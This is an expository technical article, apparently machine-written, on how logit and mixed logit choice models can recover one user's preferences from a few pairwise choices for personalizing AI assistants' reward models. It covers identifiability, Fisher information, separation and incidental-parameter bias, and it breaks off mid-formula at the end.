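# Recovering one person's values from a few choices with heterogeneous choice models

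## What does it mean to infer a person's values from choices?

Heterogeneous choice models are statistical models of how people with different tastes choose among options. Economists developed them to forecast demand for goods such as cars, and marketing researchers use them to estimate what individual customers care about. They are also relevant to a newer problem, adapting AI assistants to individual users. Developers of these assistants collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward function, a rule that scores how good each answer is. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Usually they fit one reward function for everybody. An assistant that adapts to its user needs a reward function for that person, but there may be only a handful of that person's choices to fit it to.

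Suppose an assistant shows a user two answers to the same question, and the user picks one. The short answer has 100 words and covers three useful points. The thorough answer has 400 words and covers six. After a few such choices, the assistant must estimate how much this user values brevity over thoroughness. If the user picks the short answer four times out of five, they could have a strong preference for brevity, or a mild one and some luck. Other people's choices may help to distinguish these explanations. If almost everyone else prefers thorough answers, luck becomes a more plausible explanation. The problem is to determine how much the assistant can learn about the user's values from their own choices, and how much other people's choices can add.

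### From utility to choice probabilities

A random utility model assumes that a person picks the option with the highest utility, and that an observer sees only part of that utility. Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits the utility of an option into a part $V$, which the researcher knows up to some parameters, and a remainder $\varepsilon$, which the researcher treats as random. For user $i$ and answer $j$ in the example, the first part could be

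$$V_{ij} = \beta_i^{B}\, b_j + \beta_i^{C}\, c_j,$$

where $b_j$ counts the hundreds of words that answer $j$ saves compared with a 400-word answer, and $c_j$ counts the points it covers. The weights $\beta_i$ are the user's taste coefficients, which marketing researchers call part-worths. The remainder $\varepsilon_{ij}$ holds everything else that moved the choice, such as tone, a misread sentence or the user's hurry that day.

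The randomness can come from differences between people or from variation within one person. Daniel McFadden, the economist who turned these ideas into a practical method, recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he began with a spread of tastes across people. The attributes of the options set a threshold in that spread, and the share of people on each side gives the choice probabilities. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, instead describe a single decision maker who acts differently in the same situation on different occasions. A model of one user needs to include both and keep them separate, with variation between occasions in $\varepsilon$ and lasting differences between people in $\beta_i$.

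To get probabilities, one more assumption is necessary. In the logit model the remainders are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability of a value below $s$ is $\exp(-e^{-s})$. Write $\Delta$ for the short answer's $V$ minus the thorough answer's. If the short answer's remainder happens to equal $s$, the user picks it whenever the thorough answer's remainder falls below $s + \Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(s+\Delta)})$. Averaging over all values of $s$, with the substitution $t = e^{-s}$, gives

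$$P(\text{short}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, e^{-t e^{-\Delta}}\, dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{e^{V_{\text{short}}}}{e^{V_{\text{short}}}+e^{V_{\text{thorough}}}}.$$

With $\beta_i^B = 0.5$ and $\beta_i^C = 0.3$, the short answer has $V = 2.4$ and the thorough one has $V = 1.8$. The difference is 0.6, so the user picks the short answer 65% of the time.

The step from two options to many is short. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, compares one option with the best of its rivals. The highest of several independent Gumbel utilities again follows a Gumbel distribution, now centred on $\ln \sum_j e^{V_j}$ over the rivals, so the choice reduces to the two-option case. The result is

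$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

If the assistant adds a 200-word answer that covers four points ($V = 2.2$), the probabilities become 42% for the short answer, 35% for the new one and 23% for the thorough one. The odds of short against thorough stay at 1.8 to 1. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 by assuming this property, that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. According to Train, McFadden completed the link to utility in 1974 by showing that the formula requires the remainders to follow an extreme-value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel.

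The two-option formula, also known by the older name Bradley–Terry model, is the usual basis for training reward models from human comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies it as a binary logit with the reward $r$ in place of $V$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The statistical problem is the same as in the example, although a language model supplies thousands of features instead of two.

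### What choices leave open

Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would fit only one value of it. Choices never identify the level of utility, because adding 10 to the utility of both answers leaves $\Delta$ and every probability unchanged. The user's picks therefore can't show whether both answers were excellent or both were poor. Rawat gives a small example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine. The true rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, while the rewards recovered from preferences are 0.24 and −1.26. The gap is 1.5 in both cases, and preferences determine only this gap. The shift also differs between an engine with low mileage and one with high mileage. For the assistant, this means rewards for answers to different questions have no common zero unless someone supplies one. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique once the analyst knows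 its value for a reference action. A "neither" button can serve as that reference, though utilities then have meaning only relative to rejecting both answers.

Suppose the remainders have a scale parameter $\mu$, with larger values meaning less noise. As $\mu$ falls to zero, all options become equally likely, and as it grows without limit, the user always picks the option with the higher $V$. The choice probabilities depend on $\mu V$, and Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that the data identify only the products $\mu\beta$. The usual convention sets $\mu = 1$, so a taste coefficient measures the strength of a taste relative to the noise in the person's choices. If both of the user's coefficients double, the probability of picking the short answer rises from 65% to 77%, but choice data cannot show whether the user's tastes are twice as strong or the noise is half as large.

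Ratios of coefficients don't have this problem, because $\mu$ cancels. The user in the example would give up $0.5/0.3 \approx 1.7$ points of coverage to save a hundred words, whatever the noise. Economists report tastes in this form when one attribute is a price. *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a CRAN guide to software for these models, reports a regression on choices between train trips. The coefficients are 0.824 for a step down in comfort and 0.285 for each euro of price, so travellers would pay about 2.9 euros to avoid the less comfortable class. The analyst can otherwise set the level and scale freely. Arena, a site that ranks language models by visitors' votes, multiplies its Bradley–Terry coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them resemble chess ratings, without changing any predictions.

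### Tastes that vary across people

An ordinary logit model gives everyone the same coefficients. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) fitted one to votes from the same site, which was then called Chatbot Arena, and got a length coefficient of 0.249, meaning that voters favoured longer answers, other things equal. That single number cannot show whether most voters mildly prefer longer answers or whether a large group that strongly prefers them outvotes a smaller group that strongly prefers shorter ones.

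A population distribution, written $g(\beta \mid \theta)$, describes how taste coefficients are spread across people. Its parameters $\theta$ might be a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. A mixed logit model averages the logit probability over this distribution:

$$P(i \mid \theta) = \int \frac{e^{\beta^\top x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta^\top x_j}}\; g(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta,$$

where $x_j$ lists the attributes of option $j$. The integral rarely has a closed form, so software draws many values of $\beta$ from $g$, computes the logit probability for each and takes the mean. When each person makes several choices, the probabilities of those choices are multiplied inside the integral, because one person keeps the same $\beta$ throughout. This matters a good deal. Imagine that half of all users have $\Delta = 2$ in favour of short answers and half have $\Delta = -2$. A random user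 picks the short answer half the time, exactly as in a population of indifferent people. But the probability of two short picks in a row is 40%, against 25% if everyone were indifferent.

In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. But the theorem does not specify which family of distributions to use, and McFadden and Train warn that the data may still fail to identify the parameters. They also allow the coefficients to be interpreted either as real differences in taste or merely as a flexible way to fit choice probabilities. Only the first interpretation is useful for inferring what a person values.

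This distinction already matters for language models. *MixDPO* (2026) applies mixed logit to preference training by making preference strength random, but it draws a new strength for each decision. Its distribution therefore describes how much preference strength varies over a dataset, not a user's lasting tastes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates differences between users from Arena votes. Its length coefficient has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, and 9% of users prefer shorter responses when judged accuracy is the same. This is roughly the information available to the assistant in the example before its user has chosen anything.

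### Three different goals

One might want three things from such a model, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the population distribution, meaning how many users like short answers and how strongly. The second is a particular user's coefficients. The third is a prediction of which answer that user will pick next. Liu and colleagues regard choosing the target as the central statistical challenge in learning from people who differ, more important than fitting a richer model.

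Knowing how tastes vary across a population is not enough to infer one person's tastes. Train (2003), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, gives the example of anglers choosing among fishing sites, some with campgrounds. The estimated coefficient on campgrounds has a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, so 53% of anglers like campgrounds and 47% dislike them. Guessing that a given angler likes campgrounds would therefore be only slightly more accurate than chance. The first mixed logit studies, of demand for cars in 1980, used market shares and had no data on individual buyers' choices (Train 2012, *Mixed Logit*). To infer one person's tastes, the analyst has to combine the population distribution with that person's own choices. The result is an individual posterior, a distribution over that person's coefficients.

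Good prediction also doesn't require knowing any individual's tastes. Suppose nine users in ten pick the thorough answer 90% of the time, and the tenth picks the short answer 90% of the time. An assistant that guesses "thorough" for everybody is right in 82% of cases, but it is wrong 90% of the time for the users who prefer short answers.

Predictions for a single user can mislead in the same way. If every pair differs by 300 words and three points, coefficients of 0.5 per 100 words and 0.3 per point fit exactly as well as coefficients of 0.2 and 0, since both make $\Delta$ equal to 0.6. But if the short answer in a new pair saves only 100 words and still loses three points, the first set of coefficients gives it a 40% chance of being chosen, while the second gives it 55%. Real data show a similar ambiguity at the population level. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*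 finds that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy if the model rules out negative weights. Without that restriction, the data fit just as well with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers, so the fit to the votes can't establish which account of users' preferences is correct.

An assistant that knew the user's coefficients exactly would still correctly predict only 65% of the choices between the original two answers, because those choices also depend on the remainder $\varepsilon$. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that the estimated tastes are wrong. Knowing this user's tastes perfectly would also tell the assistant very little about the next user's.

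### In what sense these are values

Taste coefficients are values in the narrow sense of rates at which a person trades one attribute for another, over the kinds of options that person has faced. The estimated rates depend on which attributes the analyst records. For example, LMSYS cautions that longer chatbot answers may also be better in substance, perhaps because they include step-by-step reasoning. If a model of a user's choices between answers includes length but not quality, the length coefficient absorbs some of the user's taste for quality.

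What people say they care about is a different kind of evidence from their choices, and the two may not agree. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the weights behind people's choices among AI responses with their own statements. Requests for shorter or longer answers tracked the weight a person put on length, but general priorities, taken on their own, had no detectable relation to it. It would therefore be a mistake to read a length coefficient as a sign of a deeper commitment, such as a commitment to efficiency. Rawat similarly argues that a learned reward shows what is good for people only under further assumptions about what produced their choices.

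This narrowness matters once an assistant acts on an estimate. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), language models answered questions with and without a cue that the user prefers short answers. With the cue, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 70% of the items critical to the user's decision, down from 88%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 89%, down from 96%. Both models cut optional items more heavily, and most of the loss came from writing less. If a user has only chosen between answers that both contained the critical items, those choices give no evidence about whether the user would give up a critical item for a shorter answer.

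## What can one person's choices show on their own?

Suppose the assistant knows nothing about other users and has to estimate this user's coefficients from their own picks. With enough picks, it can. The user in the example picks the short answer 65% of the time when it saves 300 words and loses three points, and 40% of the time when it saves 100 words and loses three points. The logit formula turns these frequencies back into utility differences, which gives two equations:

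$$3\beta^B - 3\beta^C = 0.6, \qquad \beta^B - 3\beta^C = -0.4.$$

The only solution is $\beta^B = 0.5$ and $\beta^C = 0.3$. Unlimited choices by one person can therefore identify that person's coefficients, at least relative to the noise in their choices. But the assistant may have only ten choices. The CRAN guide warns that person-by-person estimates are consistent only when there are many choices from each person, and analysts rarely have that many.

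### What error-free choices reveal

A user who never makes a mistake picks the short answer exactly when $\beta^\top x_t > 0$, where $x_t$ holds the attribute differences between the two answers in question $t$, short minus thorough. On a graph with one axis for each coefficient, $\beta^\top x_t = 0$ is a straight line through the origin, and each pick rules out everything on one side of it. If the user picks the short answer in the 300-word pair, then $\beta^B > \beta^C$. If they also pick the thorough answer in the 100-word pair, then $\beta^B < 3\beta^C$. The two picks leave a wedge of possible coefficients, in which the user would give up between one and three points of coverage to save 100 words (the true figure is 1.7).

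More questions can narrow the wedge, but it still extends without limit, because an error-free user with coefficients twice as large would make all the same choices. Only mistakes provide information about the scale of the coefficients. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) assumes error-free choices, so it fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to one. Under that rule, the two choices put the weight on brevity between 0.50 and 0.75.

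With $K$ attributes, each line becomes a hyperplane and the wedge becomes a many-sided cone. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses this geometry to find questions that earlier answers have already settled. If a new question's hyperplane doesn't cross the remaining region, the user's answer is certain. For instance, the assistant can predict that the user above will pick an answer that saves 200 words and loses only one point, even though it still doesn't know the coefficients.

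The attribute differences must also span all $K$ dimensions, which takes at least $K$ questions. Otherwise, some change in the coefficients leaves every utility difference the same, and repeating the questions cannot detect it. As in the earlier example, pairs that all trade 300 words against three points reveal only $\beta^B - \beta^C$. Longer answers usually cover more points, so ordinary use of an assistant may rarely produce a pair that separates length from coverage.

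### A lower limit on the number of questions

A series of $T$ choices between two options has $2^T$ possible outcomes, so any method of turning choices into estimates can distinguish at most $2^T$ types of person. Suppose the assistant wants to place each of eight coefficients in one of ten intervals, which gives $10^8$ possible combinations. Since $2^{26}$ is about 67 million and $2^{27}$ is about 134 million, the assistant needs at least 27 answers, even if the user makes no mistakes and every question is ideal.

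Jamieson and Nowak apply the same argument to rankings. They assume that items have known positions in a space and that a person prefers items closer to some ideal point. For ten items in two dimensions, their formula gives 916 possible rankings, compared with 3.6 million without these assumptions, so finding a person's ranking takes at least ten comparisons. If the pairs are chosen at random, an even chance of finding it requires at least 32 of the 45 possible pairs, so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

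Mistakes raise the minimum number of answers needed, because a noisy answer carries less than one bit of information. If each answer matched the user's real preference 80% of the time, it would carry at most 0.28 bits, and recovering the eight coefficients would take at least roughly 100 answers. At 65%, it would take at least about 400. These calculations treat all $10^8$ combinations as equally plausible beforehand. If most combinations are rare among people, fewer answers may be enough.

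### How much one noisy choice reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down a coefficient. For a single attribute, let $y = 1$ if the user picks the short answer and $y = 0$ otherwise, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$. The log-likelihood of the choice is $y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$. Since $p$ changes with $\beta$ at the rate $x\,p(1-p)$, the slope of the log-likelihood simplifies to $x(y-p)$, the form that Arellano (2003), in *Discrete Choices with Panel Data*, gives for the logit model. The information is the variance of this slope. Because $y$ has variance $p(1-p)$,

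$$I(\beta) = x^2\, p(1-p).$$

The information from independent choices adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. With $x = 1$ and $p$ near one half, each choice contributes about a quarter, so the standard error is about $2/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.63 after 10 choices and 0.2 after 100. The user's coefficient on brevity is 0.5, so ten such choices can't reliably show whether they like short answers. Reducing the standard error to half the coefficient would take 64 choices. Larger differences between the answers help, because information grows with $x^2$, but only until the choice becomes so obvious that $p(1-p)$ falls close to zero.

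With several coefficients, the information becomes a matrix, the sum of $p(1-p)\,x_t x_t^\top$ over the questions. Its inverse gives the variances and exists only if the attribute differences span all the dimensions. Suppose the user answers the 300-word pair five times and the 100-word pair five times. The standard errors are then about 0.65 for brevity and 0.48 for coverage, both larger than the coefficients. If the coefficient on coverage were already known, the standard error for brevity would fall to 0.29, so more than half of the uncertainty about brevity comes from having to estimate both coefficients from the same ten choices.

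### When choices look too consistent

Standard errors of this kind are large-sample approximations, and with few choices there may be no finite estimate. Maximum likelihood estimates are the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. If the user picks the short answer five times out of five from the same pair, the likelihood is $p^5$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the short answer. This keeps rising as the utility difference grows, so the best estimate of the difference is infinite. A user who picks the short answer 65% of the time will make the same choice all five times 12% of the time. If their choices were half as noisy, this would happen 27% of the time.

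Statisticians call this problem separation. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, explain the general condition, which Albert and Anderson established. A finite estimate exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every set of coefficients predicts at least one choice correctly and at least one incorrectly. Geometrically, separation means that some wedge or cone remains after all the cuts. Any coefficients inside it fit every choice, and scaling them up improves the fit. Maximum likelihood therefore gives a finite estimate only once the user has made a set of choices that no error-free user could have made.

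A perfect fit can also be weak evidence. Candès and Sur describe a result by Thomas Cover about answers that are pure coin flips. In large samples, some set of coefficients almost always fits every answer if there are fewer than two answers per coefficient, and almost never does if there are more. Cover's exact formula also applies to small samples. With eight coefficients, the chance of a perfect fit is 98% for ten coin flips, 50% for 16 and 5% for 24. An assistant that matches all ten of a user's picks with eight coefficients has therefore learned very little about whether those coefficients are right.

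Users with stronger preferences are more likely to get infinite estimates. Candès and Sur proved that, when the attributes follow a normal distribution, the number of answers per coefficient needed for finite estimates rises with the strength of the signal. For example, it rises from two to about four if one response has a 90% probability whatever the attributes.

The same thing can happen when an analyst scores whole options instead of attributes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that an option that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score in that model. It describes two closely related remedies, a penalty on large values and a prior distribution. Both give finite estimates, but the result can depend heavily on the prior. For the five short picks, a normal prior on the utility difference, centred on zero with a standard deviation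 of 1, gives a most probable difference of 1.2. This implies that the user picks the short answer 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, the difference is 2.7 and the user picks the short answer 94% of the time. Five identical picks do little to show which prior is better.

### Why more people don't help separate estimates

Running the same estimation for each of an assistant's million users wouldn't make any one user's estimate more precise, because each user's likelihood depends only on that user's choices. The standard error after ten choices would still be about 0.63.

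The extra data from new users often does not improve the estimate of even what all users share, because each new user also brings new unknowns. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this incidental parameters problem in 1948. In one of their examples, all groups share a single variance, but each has its own mean. With $T$ observations per group, the estimate of the variance averages $(T-1)/T$ times the true value, so with two observations it averages half the true variance, however many groups there are.

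In a logit model, the error goes the other way. Suppose each user chooses between a short and a thorough answer twice. User $i$ has a personal leaning $\alpha_i$ toward short answers. On the second occasion, the interface lists the short answer first, which adds the same amount $\delta$ to everyone's utility for it. The analyst estimates $\delta$ together with a separate $\alpha_i$ for each user. Arellano works through this case, which goes as follows:

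- For users who make the same choice both times, the estimate of $\alpha_i$ runs off to plus or minus infinity. Their choices then have probability one for any value of $\delta$, so these users contribute nothing to its estimate.
- For users who switch in either direction, the likelihood is highest at $\alpha_i = -\delta/2$. With $F(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, it equals $F(\delta/2)^2$ for a switch to the short answer and $(1-F(\delta/2))^2$ for a switch away from it.
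- The estimate $\hat\delta$ therefore makes $F(\hat\delta/2)$ equal to the share of switchers who moved to the short answer.
- In the true model, a switch to the short answer is $e^{\delta}$ times as likely as a switch away from it, whatever the user's leaning. With many users, the share approaches $F(\delta)$.

$\hat\delta$ therefore converges to $2\delta$. Each switcher's estimated leaning cancels half of the estimated position effect, so the estimated effect has to be twice the true one to fit the data. If the true value is 0.5, the analyst will report about 1.0, and a larger sample will narrow the confidence interval around that wrong value.

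Fernández-Val and Weidner (2017), in *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models*, give a rule of thumb that the bias is on the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With one personal parameter and $T$ choices per user, that ratio is about $1/T$, and adding users doesn't change it. With eight personal coefficients and ten choices per user, it is about 0.8, which is far too large for an approximation that assumes small errors.

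Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, measured the bias by simulating 1,000 people, each with their own intercept. The table shows the average logit estimate of a shared coefficient whose true value is 1, and the estimated effect on choice probabilities divided by the true effect.

| Choices per person | Estimated coefficient | Estimated effect on probability |
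|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

Raising the number of people from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias, but more choices per person reduced it sharply. In a similar simulation with a probit model, which is like the logit but with normally distributed remainders, Greene also ignored the differences between people and fitted a single intercept for everybody. With three choices per person, this gave more accurate estimates of the shared coefficients than separate intercepts did.

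Some models fail more severely. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters*, from 2026, studies a frontier model, which economists use to separate a firm's inefficiency from random noise. When each unit has its own effect, maximum likelihood can remove one of these two error components. This degenerate solution fitted better than the sensible one in each of ten samples in the paper, even with ten observations per unit.

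In preference learning, too few choices per person can make a shared quantity impossible to estimate. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) considers users who each have their own ideal item but share one measure of how similar items are, where items have $d$ dimensions. If each user makes $d$ or fewer comparisons, then for almost any set of items even infinitely many users reveal nothing about the shared measure, because the analyst can make any measure fit the data perfectly by adjusting the users' ideal items. This holds even if users report exactly how much closer one item is to their ideal than another. But if the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few dimensions, the analyst can learn the measure within each group and combine the results.

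### What conditional likelihood can rescue

The two-choice example also suggests a way to avoid the bias. Among users who switch, the direction of the switch doesn't depend on $\alpha_i$, so the analyst can fit $F(\delta)$ to the share who moved to the short answer without estimating anyone's leaning. Georg Rasch introduced this method, conditional likelihood, for educational tests, and Gary Chamberlain adapted it to economics. With more choices, the analyst treats as given how many times each user picked the short answer and uses only which occasions those were. The estimate is consistent as the number of users grows, however their leanings vary.

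The method depends heavily on the logit formula. For two choices per person, Chamberlain showed that no other distribution of the remainders lets the analyst estimate the shared coefficients at the usual rate, with errors shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025), in *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects for panel and network*, show that the method also needs more choices per person as more of the model varies between people. If each user's leaning drifts over time at its own rate, the analyst generally needs at least four choices per person to identify the shared coefficient. Conditioning doesn't rule out infinite estimates either. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates of the Binary Logit* (2020) gives an artificial dataset for which the statistical package Stata returns spurious results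 instead of reporting that no estimate exists.

Conditional likelihood also discards a lot of data. With $\delta = 0.5$, half of the users with no leaning switch, but only 18% of those with a leaning of 2 do, so the estimate draws mostly on people with weak preferences. More importantly, the method doesn't estimate $\alpha_i$, the taste the assistant was meant to learn. Without the leanings, the assistant can't compute the probability that a given user will pick the short answer, or even the average effect of position on that probability. If every coefficient varies by person, the method has no shared coefficient to estimate.

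To recover the leanings as well, an analyst can assume something about how they vary across people. Arellano describes a trade-off in which leaving the distribution of leanings unrestricted usually requires stricter assumptions about the choices themselves. A wrong assumption about leanings can bias the estimates. In Greene's probit simulation, people's leanings were correlated with the attributes of their options, but one of the fitted models assumed they were not. With eight choices per person, that model's estimates of two coefficients averaged 0.25 and 2.29, when the true value of both was 1. An assistant could run into the same problem if users who like brevity also tend to ask questions with short answers.

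## When do choices reveal how tastes vary across a population?

Before the assistant can use other people's choices to learn about one user, it needs to estimate how tastes are distributed across the population. Analysts often assume that this distribution is normal and estimate only its mean and spread. If choice data couldn't distinguish a normal distribution from other shapes, that assumption would affect every later conclusion about individuals. Analysts had used mixed logit for about thirty years before Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved, in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, that choices can reveal the distribution without any assumption about its shape. Under their conditions, only one distribution fits an unlimited amount of data.

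### How single choices can reveal a distribution

Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, an earlier version of the same work, give a proof that recovers the distribution one moment at a time (the moments of $\beta$ are the averages of $\beta$, $\beta^2$, $\beta^3$ and so on). Suppose the assistant shows each user three answers that cover the same points. Two have the same length and the third is $x$ hundred words shorter. A user with brevity coefficient $\beta$ picks the shorter answer with probability $h(\beta x)$, where $h(z) = e^z/(e^z+2)$. The share of all users who pick it is

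$$P(x) = \int h(\beta x)\, g(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

When $x = 0$, the share is one third. Each differentiation with respect to $x$ brings out another factor of $\beta$, so at $x = 0$

$$P'(0) = \tfrac{2}{9}\,E[\beta], \qquad P''(0) = \tfrac{2}{27}\,E[\beta^2], \qquad P'''(0) = -\tfrac{2}{27}\,E[\beta^3].$$

The left-hand sides come from the data and the fractions from the logit formula, so the slope of the curve gives the mean taste, its second derivative gives the average square and hence the variance, and higher derivatives give the other moments. If the moments don't grow too fast (Carleman's condition), only one distribution has them. Normal distributions meet this condition, but lognormal distributions, which analysts often use for coefficients that must be positive, do not.

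The method would fail if any of the derivatives were zero. Bajari and colleagues rule this out by writing each derivative as a polynomial in $J$, the number of rival options, with first and last coefficients of 1 or −1. Any whole-number root must divide the last coefficient, so a derivative could be zero only at $J = 1$. With three or more options, $J$ is at least 2, so the method can recover every moment.

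The argument uses only the share of people who pick each option at each $x$. One choice per person is enough, and the analyst doesn't need to know who made it. In return, the theorem makes strong assumptions:

- Utility is a weighted sum of the attributes plus a random remainder.
- The attributes are continuous and vary at least slightly around the point where the options are equal.
- People's tastes are independent of the attributes of the options they face.
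- The remainders follow the logit model's Gumbel distribution, with the same scale for everyone.

An AI assistant may not meet these conditions. Word counts are nearly continuous, but the number of useful points in an answer is a whole number, and Bajari and colleagues knew of no work on identifying the distribution of coefficients for such attributes. In ordinary chat logs, tastes may also be correlated with attributes, as in Greene's simulation, but a developer could prevent this by choosing answer lengths at random. The theorem covers separate choices, so sequences of actions by people who plan ahead need further assumptions.

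The logit assumption is easier to relax. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020) shows how to recover the moments of the coefficients without specifying how the remainders are distributed. The method instead uses the fact that when people maximize utility, their average choices are the slopes of a convex function. It still requires that the coefficients be independent of the remainders and that each option's attributes affect only that option's utility, along with a further assumption to fix the scale.

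### Why two options are harder than three

Most preference data for language models come from choices between two answers, the case $J = 1$. The two-option logit curve is symmetric around 50%, so all its even derivatives vanish at zero. Choice shares then give the average of $\beta$ but not the average of $\beta^2$.

In the earlier example, a population split evenly between brevity coefficients of 2 and −2 per hundred words looks indifferent to length when each user chooses once between two answers. But if each user chooses once among three answers, one of them 100 words shorter than the other two, the divided population picks the shorter answer 42.5% of the time and an indifferent population picks it 33.3% of the time. When each user answers only one question, adding a third answer can therefore provide information that no number of two-answer questions would.

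To extend the theorem to two options, Bajari and colleagues assume that a person's coefficients are statistically independent of one another. The average of $\beta_B^2 \beta_C$ then equals the average of $\beta_B^2$ times the average of $\beta_C$. The data identify the averages of $\beta_B^2 \beta_C$ and $\beta_C$, and dividing the first by the second gives the average of $\beta_B^2$, provided that the average of $\beta_C$ isn't zero. For example, suppose everyone also puts a weight of 0.3 on each useful point, and one answer is 100 words shorter and makes three more useful points. It gets 60% of the picks in the divided population and 71% in the population that is indifferent to length. However, independence rules out the plausible case where users who like short answers care less about coverage. Hidehiko Ichimura and Scott Thompson had earlier made a different assumption for two-option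 choices, that everyone likes a particular attribute, such as coverage, and that all attributes vary without limit.

### Why more data may help only slowly

The theorem requires only small differences between answers, but estimating how tastes vary from small differences takes far more data. Suppose brevity coefficients follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If one of three answers is 100 words shorter, 45.3% of users pick it, compared with 45.2% if everyone had a coefficient of exactly 0.5. Even an analyst who already knew the mean would need more than 900,000 choices to detect that gap at two standard errors. If the answer is 300 words shorter, 66.6% pick it, compared with 69.1% if everyone had the same coefficient, and about 1,400 choices are enough.

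Some features of the distribution remain hard to estimate even with large differences between answers. A developer might want to know what share of users like brevity at all ($\beta > 0$). *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2016) showed that mixed logit data identify such shares, and quantiles such as the median, only irregularly. Unlimited data would reveal them, but their Fisher information is zero, so no estimator can achieve the usual square-root rate.

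This happens because logit probabilities change smoothly with $\beta$. An analyst can estimate a feature at the usual rate only if some weighted combination of choice probabilities reproduces each person's contribution to it. Any such combination also changes smoothly with $\beta$, but a person's contribution to the share who like brevity jumps from zero to one as $\beta$ passes zero. For example, if two answers differ by 100 words, a user with a coefficient of 0.01 picks the shorter one 50.25% of the time, and a user with a coefficient of −0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. Only the first user counts toward the share, even though the two behave almost identically.

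At the usual rate, halving an error takes four times as much data. If the error instead shrank with the fourth root of the sample size, halving it would take 16 times as much. Escanciano's result rules out the usual rate but doesn't establish the true one, and he expects estimates of such features to be unstable in practice. The share of picks that go to short answers, across the mix of questions the assistant asks, doesn't have this problem because it is a simple average of observed choices. Predicting how a population will choose is therefore much easier than estimating how many people have each preference.

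Assuming a normal distribution restores the usual rate, because the share then depends only on the mean and standard deviation. Train's estimate that 53% of anglers like campgrounds was calculated this way. But the added precision comes from the assumption. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a normal distribution implies that 5% of users dislike brevity. If half the users had a coefficient of 0.2 and half had 0.8, the mean and standard deviation would be the same, but nobody would dislike brevity.

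### How opposite populations can make the same choices

Now suppose that utility need not be a weighted sum of attributes, so each person can have any utility for each answer. Let 60% of users have a utility difference of +2 in favour of answer A and 40% have a difference of −4, which means that those who prefer B feel more strongly. The share who pick A is

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 = 0.536.$$

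The average utility difference is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$, so B gives more utility on average even though A is chosen more often. If everyone instead preferred A by the same utility difference of 0.14, A would also be chosen 53.6% of the time. When each person chooses once, no amount of data on this pair can distinguish the two populations.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and consider anonymous data, which don't show which choices came from the same person. With two or more types, no method can reliably learn from such data how answers rank by average reward. No M-estimator, a class that includes maximum likelihood and most practical learning methods, can consistently estimate the variance of reward differences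 across people. In the example, that variance is 8.64 in the divided population and zero in the uniform one.

This can reduce average utility by more than half. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider utilities between 0 and 1 and a scale parameter $\mu$ (larger means less noise). Take $\mu = 5$ and suppose that just under a fifth of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining users give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one, so users choose each answer in any pair half the time. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the choices don't reveal which answer is special.

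In general, if users make one comparison each and there are many answers, then for any method there are populations in which the best answer has about

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\mu}}{1-e^{-\mu}}$$

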